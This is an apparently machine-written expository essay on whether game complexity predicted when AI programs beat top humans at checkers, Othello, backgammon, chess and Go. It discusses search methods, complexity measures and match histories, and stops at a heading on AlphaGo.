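# Did rule complexity predict when AI beat humans at each game?

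## How game complexity is measured, and what counts as beating humans

Researchers have used games to test artificial intelligence since the 1950s because the rules are short, the winner is clear and there are strong human players to compare with. Programs have matched those players at very different times in different games. *Student of Games* (2021), a paper on a single program that learns several kinds of game, puts the first big milestone in 1997, when the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. The comparable result in the board game Go came in 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the professional Lee Sedol.

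People usually explain why AI beat humans at some games later than others by the games' rules. Go gives a player more moves to choose from than chess does. Poker players cannot see each other's cards, both sides in the video game StarCraft II act at the same time, and players of the board game Diplomacy bargain with each other before they move. If this explanation is right, a forecaster could take a task that machines cannot yet do, assess how much of each feature it has, and estimate how long people will stay ahead at it.

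Testing whether rule complexity predicted when AI beat humans requires defining two terms that are less precise than they sound, namely how complex a game is and when a machine has beaten humans at it.

### Counting positions and lines of play

A ply is one move by one player. The branching factor is the average number of legal moves a player has at a turn. State-space complexity is the number of legal positions that can arise in a game. Game-tree complexity is the number of end points in the tree of possible play, a diagram in which every legal move starts a new branch. *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (Allis, 1994) gave the definitions of the two complexities that later work has kept, and used tic-tac-toe to show how they differ. Each of the nine squares is empty, a cross or a nought, which makes 3^9 = 19,683 arrangements, but only 5,478 of these can occur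 in play. The tree is much bigger because players can reach the same position by many routes. With nine first moves, eight replies and so on, it has about 9! = 362,880 end points.

Allis's game-tree complexity is the number of end points in a tree that includes every legal move and runs just deep enough to settle the result under perfect play. Nobody can build that tree for chess, so people estimate its size by raising the branching factor to the length of an average game in plies. Allis took 35 legal moves per position and 80 plies, and 35^80 is about 10^123. Claude Shannon had made a similar estimate in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He assumed about a thousand possibilities for each pair of moves, one by White and one by Black, and forty such pairs, which gives 10^120. A machine that checked one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose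 its first move.

These figures are very rough. Olson (2014), in *A data-driven exploration of the evolution of chess*, found that the average tournament game grew from 75 plies in 1970 to 85 in 2014. Using those lengths in the formula raises the estimate from 10^116 to 10^131, but the rules had barely changed, and chess did not become a quadrillion times harder for computers. The estimate is far larger if it includes every legal game, even those in which both sides shuffle pieces for as long as the rules allow. Labelle, in *The longest possible chess game*, found that there are at least 10^29,241 legal games.

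Estimates of the number of chess positions have also changed. Shannon estimated 10^43, but Allis thought that was too low and preferred about 10^50. Tromp (2025), in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, drew two million random samples from a larger set that contains every legal position and checked what share of them could arise in a game. The resulting estimate was much closer to Shannon's than to Allis's.

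Even the branching factor depends on how the players choose their moves. *Valet* (2026), a collection of traditional card games for testing programs, measures it with players that move at random. In Skitgubbe, sensible players try to keep their hands small during the opening phase, but random players do not, so they hold more cards and have more legal moves than real players would.

### Why a large count need not mean a hard game

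Nim shows that a game with a huge number of positions can be easy to play perfectly. Players take matches from piles, and Shannon gave the rule for perfect play. A player writes the size of each pile in binary, one under another. If every column contains an even number of ones, whoever moves next will lose to a perfect opponent. For example, piles of 3, 5 and 6 become 011, 101 and 110, with two ones in each column, so the player about to move is in a losing position. Piles can be any size, so the number of possible positions has no limit, yet the rule still takes seconds to apply. A machine that played Nim perfectly already existed in 1950.

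Most games people care about have no formula like Nim's, but serious games show something similar. *Solving games* (Heule and Rothkrantz) lists eight games that researchers had solved, meaning that they had proved the result under perfect play, and compares the dates with the two complexities. Researchers solved Qubic, a three-dimensional tic-tac-toe with about 10^30 positions, in 1980, and go-moku, or five in a row, with about 10^105 positions, in 1994. Awari, an African sowing game, has only 10^12 positions but wasn't solved until 2003.

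The deciding factor was whether a shortcut existed. In qubic and go-moku, a player can make a threat that the opponent must answer at once, so a program can follow chains of threats and ignore almost everything else. The proof for qubic needed a stored move for only 2,929 positions, while researchers had to work through about 889 billion for awari. A survey by van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck (2002) concluded that decision complexity matters more than the number of positions. That may be true, but ranking the games by game-tree complexity does not match the order of the eight dates either.

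Eight games is a small sample, and proving a game's result differs from beating people, who make mistakes. Still, a game's raw size should matter most for a proof, which has to account for every possible reply. If size doesn't predict the order in which games were solved, it would be surprising if it did much better at predicting the order in which AI beat humans.

### Features that the counts leave out

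Allis limited the study to two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. This excluded cooperation between players, and with it poker and Diplomacy. The standard complexity counts were therefore developed around games like chess, and they fit many of the games that came later poorly. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, lists the size of the state space, the number of players, hidden information and simultaneous action as things that make a game complex.

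Hidden information means facts about the position that one player knows and another does not. Suppose two players each take one card from a deck of a king, a queen and a jack. The player with the queen cannot tell whether the opponent has the king or the jack. Those two positions form an information set, which is the set of all positions a player cannot tell apart given what that player has seen. The player has to choose a single action for both. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes a further difficulty, which is that a program cannot solve one part of such a game in isolation. If the opponent bets, the right reply depends on how often that opponent would bet with the jack. In chess, the best move from a position is the same however the players got there, provided the rules treat the position as the same.

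Chance, from dice or shuffled cards, widens the game tree because one decision can lead to many positions. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) gives the example of an attack with random damage, where a single order has a range of possible outcomes. Chance need not hide information, since both backgammon players see the dice. Allis nonetheless classed backgammon as a game of imperfect information, the usual technical name for hidden information, while *Student of Games* treats chance separately. The distinction is useful because a program can average over future dice rolls without guessing what an opponent knows.

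Moves are simultaneous when players choose them without seeing each other's choice for that turn, as in rock-paper-scissors. Simultaneous moves are closely related to hidden information, because the game stays the same if one player chooses first and conceals the choice. The number of possible combinations of moves also grows quickly with the number of players. If four players each have ten options, one turn has 10^4 combinations.

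The horizon is the number of decisions between a choice and the result by which a player can judge it. In an 80-ply chess game, each side makes forty moves, and a bad early move may lead to a loss much later. Real-time games can last more than an hour and involve far more decisions, and a learning program must work out which of them caused a loss.

With more than two players, hurting one rival may help another, and alliances can form and break up during play. Counting legal moves doesn't measure the effect of negotiation. A player's promise changes what the others expect, and its value depends on whether they believe it.

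None of these features has an agreed unit. *Design and Implementation of TAG* (2020), on a software framework for tabletop games, measures hidden information as the percentage of components a player cannot see at a turn. *GENSTRAT* (2026), a benchmark of 50 games for language models, measures how much a searching player gains by planning around its own cards. A game could score high on the first scale and low on the second, because the first counts face-down cards even if they never affect a decision. Judging which of two games has more hidden information is therefore partly subjective.

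### How programs choose moves

Tree search means choosing a move by working through possible continuations and evaluating where they lead. Shannon illustrated it with a position in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. If Black always picks the reply that is worst for White, White's moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. Once a program has found the +1, it can discard another move as soon as it finds one reply that brings that move down to −7, without checking the remaining replies. Programmers call this alpha-beta search. With moves in the best possible order, it cuts the work to about the square root of the full tree, which for chess still leaves around 10^62 lines.

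So a program has to stop early and guess using an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position without playing it out. For chess, Shannon suggested 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small adjustments for weak pawns and the number of moves available. A side that is up a rook but down two pawns is then 3 points ahead. The formula works only in quiet positions. Halfway through an exchange of queens, it puts one player 9 points ahead even though the other is about to recapture. Such a formula is harder to write for some games than for others, and neither complexity count measures that difficulty.

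For games with hidden information or simultaneous moves, the usual target is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, each player chooses each option at random a third of the time. Anyone who plays rock more often gains nothing against such an opponent and becomes predictable to others. Randomness is essential here, unlike in chess, where a fixed best move always exists in principle. The same logic explains bluffing in poker. In a two-player zero-sum game where the players have equal roles, an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average to any opponent. However, it is not designed to exploit weak play, and it only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. With three or more players, the guarantee against losing no longer holds.

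Reinforcement learning is training by trial, error and reward, and in self-play a program learns this way by playing against copies of itself. A tic-tac-toe program might begin with random moves, win more often after starting in the centre, and so learn to start there more often. Its copy improves too, so the program faces a stronger opponent as it gets better. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information, but that in other games it can cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that plays rock trains a successor to play paper, which trains one to play scissors, which trains one to play rock again. Each version beats the one before it without being a better player overall. This is perhaps the best theoretical reason to expect hidden information to delay machines,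 since it removes the guarantee of convergence from self-play, one of the main training methods.

### What counts as beating humans

The weakest standard is a single win over a champion. The next is winning a match of several games under conditions agreed beforehand. A program at top-human level gets results about equal to those of the best human players. A superhuman program reliably outperforms them over enough games to rule out luck. The strongest standard is solving the game.

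A single win can mean little. In the early 1990s the draughts program Truus beat the reigning world champion in a game of speed draughts, but Allis ranked it around 40th in the world at normal tournament speed. In Othello, a program won a game against the world champion in 1980. By 1994, Allis reported, several programs had clearly higher ratings than the strongest humans. In the famous 1997 match, the program Logistello beat the world champion 6–0 (Hsu, 2013, *Games solved*). The date for Othello is thus 1980, 1994 at the latest, or 1997, depending on the standard used, and these milestones need not come in order. This seventeen-year range is almost as long as the nineteen-year gap between chess and Go that complexity is supposed to explain.

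A game can be solved to three degrees. It is ultra-weakly solved if the result of perfect play from the starting position has been proved, even if nobody knows how to achieve it. The board game Hex was long solved only to this degree on large boards. The first player must have a winning strategy, but the proof does not show what it is. A weak solution adds a strategy for reaching the best result from the starting position, and a strong solution covers every legal position. Allis counted a game as solved only if it was at least weakly solved. If a game is a draw under perfect play, a program with a weak solution will never lose, but it may fail to exploit a beginner's mistakes. Modern chess programs are far stronger than any human, though chess remains unsolved.

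Luck makes it harder to establish that an AI has met any standard for beating humans except a proof. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (2015) describes measuring a game's depth by the longest chain of players in which each beats the next at least 60 percent of the time. If one player beats the next in that chain exactly 60 percent of the time, with no draws, the weaker player will still win a best-of-five match almost a third of the time. By the usual statistical standard, it takes about 100 games to tell a 60 percent score from an even contest. A 55 percent score takes about 400, and 51 percent nearly 10,000, because halving the edge quadruples the number of games needed.

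In chess, a much better player wins nearly every time, so a short match is enough to show who is stronger. In games with cards or dice, luck can give the worse player a good result in any single round, so the better player's edge per round is small and the match must be far longer. The backgammon program BKG beat the world champion in 1979, but over so few games that Allis doubted it was the stronger player.

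### Testing the explanation

Checkers, Go, poker, StarCraft II, the team video game Dota 2, Diplomacy and the board game Stratego differ widely in all these features, which makes them a reasonable test. For each feature, we want to know whether AI beat humans later at games with more of it, using the same standard for beating humans in each game as far as the matches allow. We also want to know whether anyone could have worked out the date beforehand from only the rules and what people knew at the time.

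Predicting the date in advance is the much harder test. With half a dozen features and not many more games, some feature is likely to match the dates by chance, and it is easy to pick out that feature afterwards. The dates also depend on factors outside the rules, such as the speed of computers and how many people were working on each game, so the rules alone can't show whether a late date reflects a game's difficulty or a lack of research. Allis, for example, thought Chinese chess programs lagged behind Western chess programs mainly because researchers had put less work into them.

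## Checkers, Othello, backgammon and chess

Checkers has a smaller game tree than Othello or chess, so programs should have beaten humans at it first if tree size decided the order. Allis put the average number of legal moves in checkers at only 2.8 and the average game at 70 plies, which gives a tree with about 10^31 end points. Many people in the 1960s believed that a program had already mastered the game, but that took about thirty more years. In the meantime, programs won games against the world champions of backgammon and Othello.

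In checkers, each player starts with twelve pieces on an 8×8 board. A piece moves one square diagonally forward and captures by jumping over an enemy piece to the empty square behind it. A piece that reaches the far side becomes a king, which can also move backward. A player who can capture must do so, and a player who runs out of moves loses.

### Samuel's program

Arthur Samuel started planning a checkers program in 1948 and worked on it for about three decades, mainly to study how a machine could learn. In 1963 the program won one game in an exhibition match against Robert Nealey, a capable player. Newspapers reported this as a victory over a master, and over time people came to believe that checkers was "solved" (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007, *Checkers Is Solved*), although Samuel never claimed either.

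The exaggeration led researchers to conclude that they had nothing left to learn from checkers, and they moved to chess. A team at Duke University wrote a stronger program in the 1970s and thought it might be among the ten best players in the world. The world champion, Marion Tinsley, disagreed. The two sides never arranged a match, and the team retired the program. Serious work did not resume until 1989. Neglect therefore explains the late date of AI's win at checkers at least as much as the game's difficulty does.

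### Chinook against Tinsley

Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta began writing the program Chinook in 1989. A year later it finished second to Tinsley in the US championship without losing a game, which earned it the right to play for the world title. Tinsley had lost no more than five games in four decades. The American and English federations did not want a computer playing for a human title, but Tinsley, who was bored with human opponents, resigned the title and agreed to play Chinook. The federations then created a separate man-machine championship.

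Tinsley won the first match, in London in August 1992, by four games to two, with 33 draws. Three of Chinook's losses came from opening mistakes, and the fourth was a forfeit in a drawn position. For the rematch, the programmers obtained a large collection of opening moves from another program's author, checked each position with a deep search and corrected several hundred of them. They also had a computer with twice as many processors, each five times faster.

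The rematch began in Boston in August 1994. After six draws Tinsley withdrew because of illness, and doctors diagnosed cancer a few days later. Chinook won the title by forfeit. Tinsley died the following April, so the match never showed which of them was better.

Chinook's other results give a little more evidence. In April 1994 it beat Derek Oldbury, the official champion after Tinsley's resignation, by three wins to none with nine draws. It then played three matches against Don Lafferty, whom Schaeffer's group considered the second-best human player. All 18 games of the first, in July 1994, were draws. The second, played in Boston for the title after Tinsley withdrew, ended with one win each and 18 draws. Chinook won the third, in January 1995, by one win to none with 31 draws. One decisive game in 32 is almost no evidence of who is stronger, but Chinook's longer record is more convincing.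 In 1994 and 1995 it lost one of 152 games against masters and grandmasters, whereas in 1992 it had lost seven of 99. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that by 1996 it was much stronger than every human player. The date for checkers is therefore 1992, 1994 or 1996, depending on the standard.

### How Chinook chose its moves

Chinook started with alpha-beta search, which tracks the score each side can already guarantee and skips lines of play that can no longer change the decision. In the best case, this reduces the number of positions to examine to about the square root of the number in the full tree.

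Chinook searched at least 19 plies ahead. At 2.8 moves per position, the full tree to that depth has about 300 million positions, of which a search examines about 18,000 in the best case. In chess, with 35 moves per position, even the best case at 19 plies is about 5 × 10^14. The small branching factor of checkers therefore helped a great deal, and Chinook could follow promising lines much further, occasionally to 45 plies.

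The program's evaluation function scored the position at the end of each line by adding up about two dozen features, with weights that the programmers set by hand. They tried several ways of having a computer set the weights, but none worked as well.

As in chess, the score could be badly wrong in the middle of an exchange. The programmers found that one tactic, in which a player gives up one piece and then jumps two, caused about half of the serious errors. Whether it worked could depend on 28 of the 32 squares in use, which made it very hard to write as a rule. So the team worked out the answers for eight million patterns in advance and stored them in a table. If the table showed that the tactic was available, Chinook searched that line further before scoring it. Together with a few simpler patterns, this removed roughly three quarters of the major errors.

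The endgame databases replaced the estimated score with the true result. The programmers built them backward from the end of the game, a method called retrograde analysis. In all 120 positions with one piece on the board, the side with that piece wins. From a two-piece position, every line of play either leads to a capture, and so to a one-piece position with a known result, or repeats and is a draw. The computer could therefore label all 6,972 two-piece positions as wins, losses or draws and go on to three pieces. By the 1994 rematch, the databases held 148 billion positions, including every position with seven pieces or fewer.

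During a game, Chinook searched forward until a line reached a position in the databases, then used the stored result instead of the evaluation function. The search passed these results back up the tree, so if enough lines ended in the databases, the value of the current position was also exact. In most games, Chinook could determine the final result within the first ten moves. Lafferty lost the decisive game in 1995 by heading for an ending that looked drawable but that Chinook had found many moves earlier to be a win.

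Compulsory captures in checkers suited this method. They keep the search tree narrow, because a player who can capture often has only one legal move. They also clear the board quickly, so a search that starts with most of the 24 pieces on the board can reach positions in the databases. Othello has no similar advantage because discs never leave the board. Allis pointed out that chess games are usually decided long before few enough pieces remain for the databases to apply.

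Chinook lacked Tinsley's knowledge of patterns. He could correctly judge some positions that a program would have had to search to a depth of 50 plies or more. The programmers made up for this with faster computers, larger databases and better openings, but they never found a way for Chinook to learn such patterns from its own games.

### The proof that checkers is a draw

In 2007 Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. By then the databases covered all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. Another program built a tree forward from the start of the game and picked the positions whose results the proof still required. Chinook's alpha-beta search ran on each of these for about 15 seconds. If that did not settle the result, a second search, designed for proofs, ran for 100 seconds.

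The proof covered only a tiny part of the game. To show that Black can draw, a program has to consider all of White's moves but only one good reply to each, and the same holds with the colours reversed. The team had to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 ways to play the first three plies. The forward search took around 10^14 steps, while checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, roughly 500 times as many as Allis had assumed.

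Faster computers also mattered. The team took seven years to compute the eight-piece databases the first time, finishing in 1996, and one month to recompute them in 2001. Even so, the proof came eleven years after Chinook was clearly better than people, so beating the best humans at checkers was much easier than solving it.

### Three games with larger trees

Othello, backgammon and chess are useful controls because programs reached champion level in all three during the same period, mostly with similar methods. The table lists Allis's tree sizes beside the dates for two of the weaker standards.

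| Game | Legal moves per turn | Game-tree complexity | First game won against a champion | First match won against a champion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 2.8 | 10^31 | 1992 | 1994 |
| Othello | about 10 | 10^58 | 1980 | 1997 |
| Chess | 35 | 10^123 | 1996 | 1997 |
| Backgammon | about 20 for each of 21 dice rolls | no standard estimate | 1979 | 1979 |

Tree size does put chess last, or tied for last, in both columns, but it is otherwise a poor predictor. Othello's tree is 10^27 times larger than that of checkers, yet a program won a game against the Othello champion twelve years before one did so against the checkers champion. The chess tree is 10^92 times larger than that of checkers, yet the match wins in the two games are only three years apart.

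### Othello

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A new disc turns over any enemy discs in a straight line between it and another disc of the player's colour, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. In June 1980 Northwestern University held a tournament with six programs and two people, the world champion Hiroshi Inoue and the US champion Jonathan Cerf. Each lost a game to a program, Inoue to The Moor, which came from chess master David Levy's company. Levy (1984), in *The intelligent gamer*, called Inoue's loss the first time a reigning world champion had lost to a computer in a game of pure skill. He dated it to 1981, but Rosenbloom (1981), in *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program*, placed the tournament before another held in January 1981.

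Rosenbloom had entered a program called Iago, which lost to both champions and finished fifth. After about five months of work in total, a new version won all eight of its games at the next tournament. Cerf then wrote that the top programs were equal to the best human players, if not better, but declined to play a match against Iago.

Othello programs succeeded this early because the game is awkward for people, not because the computers were powerful. According to Rosenbloom, the two best programs at Northwestern ran on microcomputers. Buro (1997), in *Frequently asked questions about the match*, explained that humans find it harder to look ahead in Othello than in chess because a single move can change the position drastically, and that overlooking one flipped disc can be disastrous. A program can update the board after each move in its search without this difficulty.

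Counting discs, the natural way to judge an Othello position, is also misleading. In one game between Iago and The Moor, The Moor led 32 discs to 2 after thirty moves, but Iago won 51–13. The Moor's discs were easy to recapture, and it had almost no good moves left. Programs also have an advantage at the end, when the board is filling up and few enough moves remain to calculate completely. Iago could do this for the last fifteen moves. Rosenbloom used it to check the 1980 world championship match and found that the finalists' moves in that phase had lost them 1.6 discs each on average.

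Still, one win against Inoue did not make The Moor as good as the best human players. In the late 1980s two researchers concluded that their program Bill was one of the best Othello players in the world, and perhaps the best. Michael Buro later tested Bill against Logistello, the strongest program of the 1990s, and found that it played about as well as Logistello did when searching only three plies ahead, which was mediocre by the human standards of 1997. Human players had improved since the 1980s, but Buro also thought that people had greatly overestimated the early programs.

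The 1997 date, by contrast, is probably too late. Logistello beat Takeshi Murakami 6–0 that year in the first full match between a program and a world champion. Althoefer (1997), in an online discussion a week later, said that the result was no surprise, though some strong players had insisted until the match that humans were better when the conditions were fair and money was at stake. Several programs already had clearly higher ratings than any human by 1994, so the early 1990s is a reasonable estimate for Othello. That is only slightly earlier than checkers, so the exception is less dramatic than the 1980 game suggests. It is still an exception, because Othello's game tree is 10^27 times larger than that of checkers, which should have meant a much later date.

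### Backgammon

In backgammon two players race their pieces around a board, and dice determine how far they can move. Two dice give 21 distinct rolls, and a player has around 20 legal plays for each. *A Parallel Network That Learns Backgammon* (Tesauro and Sejnowski, 1989) therefore puts the branching factor at about 400. Looking three plies ahead means considering about 64 million continuations in backgammon and 43,000 in chess. If branching factor determined difficulty, backgammon should have been far harder for computers than chess.

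BKG 9.8, a backgammon program written by Hans Berliner at Carnegie Mellon University, beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, by seven points to one in 1979. The match was for $5,000 but lasted only five games, and Berliner admitted that the program had been luckier with the dice. When he reviewed the match, he found that BKG had missed the best play in eight of the 73 positions where it had a real choice, whereas Villa had almost always found it. He concluded that Villa was the better player. Allis added that Villa seemed not to have taken the match seriously enough. BKG clearly played well, but 1979 is not a good date for when backgammon programs reached top-human level.

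The program that did reach it was TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro wrote at IBM and described in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995). Its evaluation function was a neural network, a formula with tens of thousands of adjustable weights, that estimated from a position how well the game would turn out. After each roll, the first versions scored the position each legal play would produce and chose the play with the best score. Later versions also searched a few plies ahead.

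TD-Gammon learned the weights by playing about 1.5 million games against itself. If it estimated a 60 percent chance of winning in one position and 70 percent after the next turn, the training method adjusted the weights to raise the first estimate slightly. At the end of the game, the training method moved the last estimate toward the actual result. Over many games, the results affected the estimates for earlier and earlier positions, so the program learned which positions were good without having to search through everything that might follow.

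This worked because people cannot search deeply in backgammon either. Tesauro and Sejnowski noted that most humans, like most programs, look only one or two plies ahead and rely on judgment. The large branching factor limited both sides, so programs did not need deep search to compete. Poor judgment had held them back, and the branching factor does not measure how hard good judgment is to learn.

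TD-Gammon lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point, 40–39. In 1998 it played 100 games against the world champion Malcolm Davis and lost by eight points. Davis and Tesauro later analysed the games and found that, except for one terrible decision to raise the stakes, the program might have played at a superhuman level. Judging individual moves removes much of the luck, so their analysis is probably better evidence than the score. By either measure, TD-Gammon was at about top-human level in the 1990s, the same decade as chess programs. Tesauro estimated that it was around 0.35 points per game stronger than BKG, which supports Berliner's doubts about the earlier match.

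### Chess

Chess programs worked in much the same way as Chinook, but they had to consider 35 possible moves per turn and got little help from endgame databases. However, they attracted far more money and attention. There had been computer chess tournaments every year since 1970. According to Levy, the best programs rated just above 1600 on the US scale in 1974, about 1850 in 1978 and 2203 in 1983, when most grandmasters were at 2500 or above. Much of that improvement came from faster machines, and forecasters later extrapolated from the trend.

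IBM's Deep Blue took this approach furthest. Its 480 chess chips supplied most of its computing power, according to Feng-hsiung Hsu's *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999). Each chip generated moves, searched and evaluated positions in hardware, and together they examined about 200 million positions per second. Logistello, which ran on an ordinary PC, examined about 160,000. In *Deep Blue* (2001), Campbell, Hoane and Hsu also credited the system's many levels of parallel processing, its deeper search of important lines, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games.

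The enormous game tree did not delay a computer win at chess for longer because a program could beat Kasparov by searching deeply and judging the resulting positions fairly well. Most of the 10^123 lines in the full tree lie beyond the depth that any player, human or machine, examines. Buro put Deep Blue's basic search depth at about 13 plies. A full tree of that depth has around 10^20 positions, which alpha-beta could at best reduce to about 10^10. At 200 million positions per second, Deep Blue would need just under a minute to search that many.

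Chess also received far more investment. The Deep Blue project took IBM eight years, with several people working full time, and its lead designers had started even earlier. The prize money for the 1997 match was $1.1 million, while Logistello and Murakami played for $4,000. Without special chips, a chess program would probably have needed more years to win, though it is hard to say how many. The three-year gap between checkers and chess thus separates the win of a small university project, in a field that researchers had abandoned for decades, from that of one of the best-funded game-playing projects in history.

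Deep Blue's win was also narrow. Kasparov had beaten its predecessor in both of their games in 1989, and he won a six-game match against Deep Blue in 1996 with three wins, two draws and one loss. In the 1997 rematch, Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three. If two equally good players draw half of their games, each has about a 39 percent chance of winning a six-game match. World championship matches between humans have lasted from 16 to 48 games, which leaves less to chance. Kasparov also had almost no information about the machine to prepare with, whereas Murakami could study hundreds of Logistello's games.

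IBM retired Deep Blue after the match, so nobody could repeat the test. The match showed that a program could compete with the world champion in 1997, but not that it was reliably better. Ten years later, Schaeffer and colleagues listed programs of superhuman strength and gave a newer program, Deep Fritz, as their example for chess. If the standard is reliable superiority, AI may have beaten humans at chess up to a decade after checkers, which fits the complexity explanation better than the usual dates do. That delay is still small, given that the game tree of chess is 10^92 times larger.

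## Go and its 250 moves per turn

Go appears to support the complexity explanation better than any other board game. Its game tree is about 10^237 times larger than the chess tree, and no program beat a top professional on the full-size board without a head start until 2016, nineteen years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. But programs also had no good way to tell who was ahead, and this probably held them back more than the size of the tree.

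Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it by filling every empty point next to its connected group. The game ends when both players pass, and the player who controls more territory wins. White gets a bonus, often 7.5 points, because Black moves first.

### Why the chess method failed

In a university seminar report, Brunner gives the usual figures of about 250 legal moves per position and 150 plies per game, which make a game tree of about 250^150, or 10^360. Brunner calls this the main reason people expected Go to remain out of reach for decades. The inputs are uncertain. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) puts them at about 200 moves and 300 plies, which would give 10^690, although it also quotes 10^360 for the tree.

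As with chess, how far ahead a program can look is a more useful measure. Searching 10^10 positions could take Deep Blue 13 plies deep in chess, but would cover only about 8 plies in Go. That is a real disadvantage, but backgammon has an even larger branching factor, and programs there made up for shallow search by evaluating positions well.

Nobody knew how to write a good evaluation function for Go. Counting pieces gives a reasonable first estimate in chess, but in Go a player with less territory may have stones better placed for later, and a stone played in the opening can affect the result hundreds of moves afterwards. Gelly and colleagues reported that the best evaluation formulas judged positions at the level of a beginner. Keh-Hsun Chen, introducing a special issue of the ICGA Journal (2002), called the machine's understanding of positions the most prominent difficulty and said the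 branching factor made things worse.

Shogi, or Japanese chess, has a game tree of about 10^226, which, like Go's, is far larger than that of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) noted in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that shogi programs had recently beaten human champions with much the same method as chess programs. Shogi programs took longer to do this than chess programs, so size may have mattered, but they didn't need a new method because people could write a usable evaluation function.

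Neglect explains less of the delay in Go than in checkers. By 2002, according to Chen, more than 50 programs had entered tournaments, students had written over a dozen doctoral theses on computer Go, and the Japanese government had included a Go program in a national computing project. Until 2000, the Ing Foundation in Taiwan also offered a prize of 40 million Taiwanese dollars, over a million US dollars, for a program that could beat trainee professionals in an even match, but nobody came close to winning it.

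### Go on a smaller board

People also play Go on a 9×9 board with the same rules, so the size of the game can change while almost everything else stays the same. In 2009, Fuego became the first program to beat a top professional in an even 9×9 game, defeating Zhou Junxun in 44 moves. Ignoring captures, there are about 10^78 ways to play the first 44 moves on a 9×9 board. Filling all 81 points would raise the figure to about 10^120, still below the 10^123 usually given for chess.

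Programs took years longer to master 9×9 Go than chess, though they should have mastered both at about the same time if tree size decided the date. Gelly and colleagues date the first win by a program against a professional to 2007, in a 9×9 game with ten minutes per side. Professionals stayed ahead for years after that, according to computer-go.info, a website that lists matches between people and Go programs from 1986 to 2017. In November 2012 the program Zen lost all six of its even 9×9 games against three professionals. In February 2014, seventeen years after Deep Blue's win, it lost four more against two others.

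Board size still affected how well programs played. In 2009 programs could sometimes win an even 9×9 game against Zhou, but on the full board they needed a seven-stone handicap, placing seven stones before Zhou's first move. In the University of Alberta's match report *Brisbane, June 11-12, 2012* (2012), Fuego's programmers wrote that the program could not yet challenge strong players on the 13×13 board without a handicap.

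These results don't completely separate the two problems, because a bigger board also makes positions harder to judge. More groups of stones affect each other, and moves take longer to show their effect. But the size of the game tree alone doesn't easily explain the 9×9 results.

Experts seem to have overestimated how much the smaller board would help programs. Hsu records a forecast from 1990 that by 2000 programs would beat most people at 9×9 Go but still be amateurs on the full 19×19 board. A second forecast, made in 2000, was that by 2010 they would equal the world champion at 9×9 but remain amateurs at 19×19. Programs did play at amateur level on the full board in 2010, but the forecast was far too optimistic about 9×9.

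### Monte Carlo tree search

The first big advance came in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which made an evaluation function unnecessary. Monte Carlo methods make estimates by random sampling. To judge a Go position, a program can play the rest of the game many times with partly random moves for both sides, scoring each finished game using only the rules. If Black wins 700 of 1,000 of these playouts, the program estimates Black's chances at 70 percent.

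The moves in a playout are often poor, but the average result is still informative. If most reasonable continuations lead to a win for Black, Black has a good position against an opponent who makes mistakes. The randomness also helps, because a program that always continued the same way would repeat the same error in every playout.

Monte Carlo tree search uses these playouts to build a tree, one position at a time. Starting from the current position, the program follows the most promising moves through the tree it has built so far. When it reaches the edge, it plays the rest of the game semi-randomly. It then updates the win count of every position it passed through in the tree and adds the first new position it reached. After many thousands of repetitions, the tree is deep along the good moves and shallow elsewhere.

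Always following the move with the best record would be a mistake, because a good move can do badly in its first few playouts. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári therefore added a bonus for moves that the program had rarely tried. In their version, called UCT, the score of a move is

W/N + C × √(ln T / N),

where W is the number of playouts the move has won, N is the number of times the program has tried it, T is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and C is a constant that sets the size of the bonus. For example, suppose C is 1, move A has won 48 of 80 playouts and move B has won 10 of 20. A has the better record, 0.60 against 0.50, but its bonus is only 0.24, while B's is 0.48. The program tries B next. As it tries B more often, B's bonus shrinks, and B stays in contention only if it wins. With enough time and a large enough C, this method is certain to find the best move,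 but it may take extremely long.

Go programs used knowledge about the game to speed up the search. In Go, a good point is often good no matter what happens elsewhere on the board, so the program MoGo gave a move credit for a playout's result even if the player made that move much later. In a small example from Gelly and colleagues, this gave the program nine results for a move instead of one. MoGo also used patterns from expert games to decide which moves to try first. With these additions, it played best with C set to zero, which removed the exploration bonus.

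Go programs improved quickly. Amateur Go ranks run from 30 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan up to 7 dan, and each rank is worth about one handicap stone. Before 2006 the best programs on KGS, a popular Go server, were ranked 6 kyu. They could play much worse against someone who understood their weaknesses. In 1998 Martin Müller, a strong amateur who also wrote Go programs, gave The Many Faces of Go 29 stones and still won. By 2012 Zen had reached 4 dan on KGS, nine ranks above the old programs and in the top 5 percent of about 30,000 ranked players. That March it beat Takemiya Masaki, a 9-dan professional, first with five stones and then with four.

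Progress then slowed, and programs remained far below the world's best players. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a 6-dan amateur, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in an even match in 2014 and Zen by the same score in 2015.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

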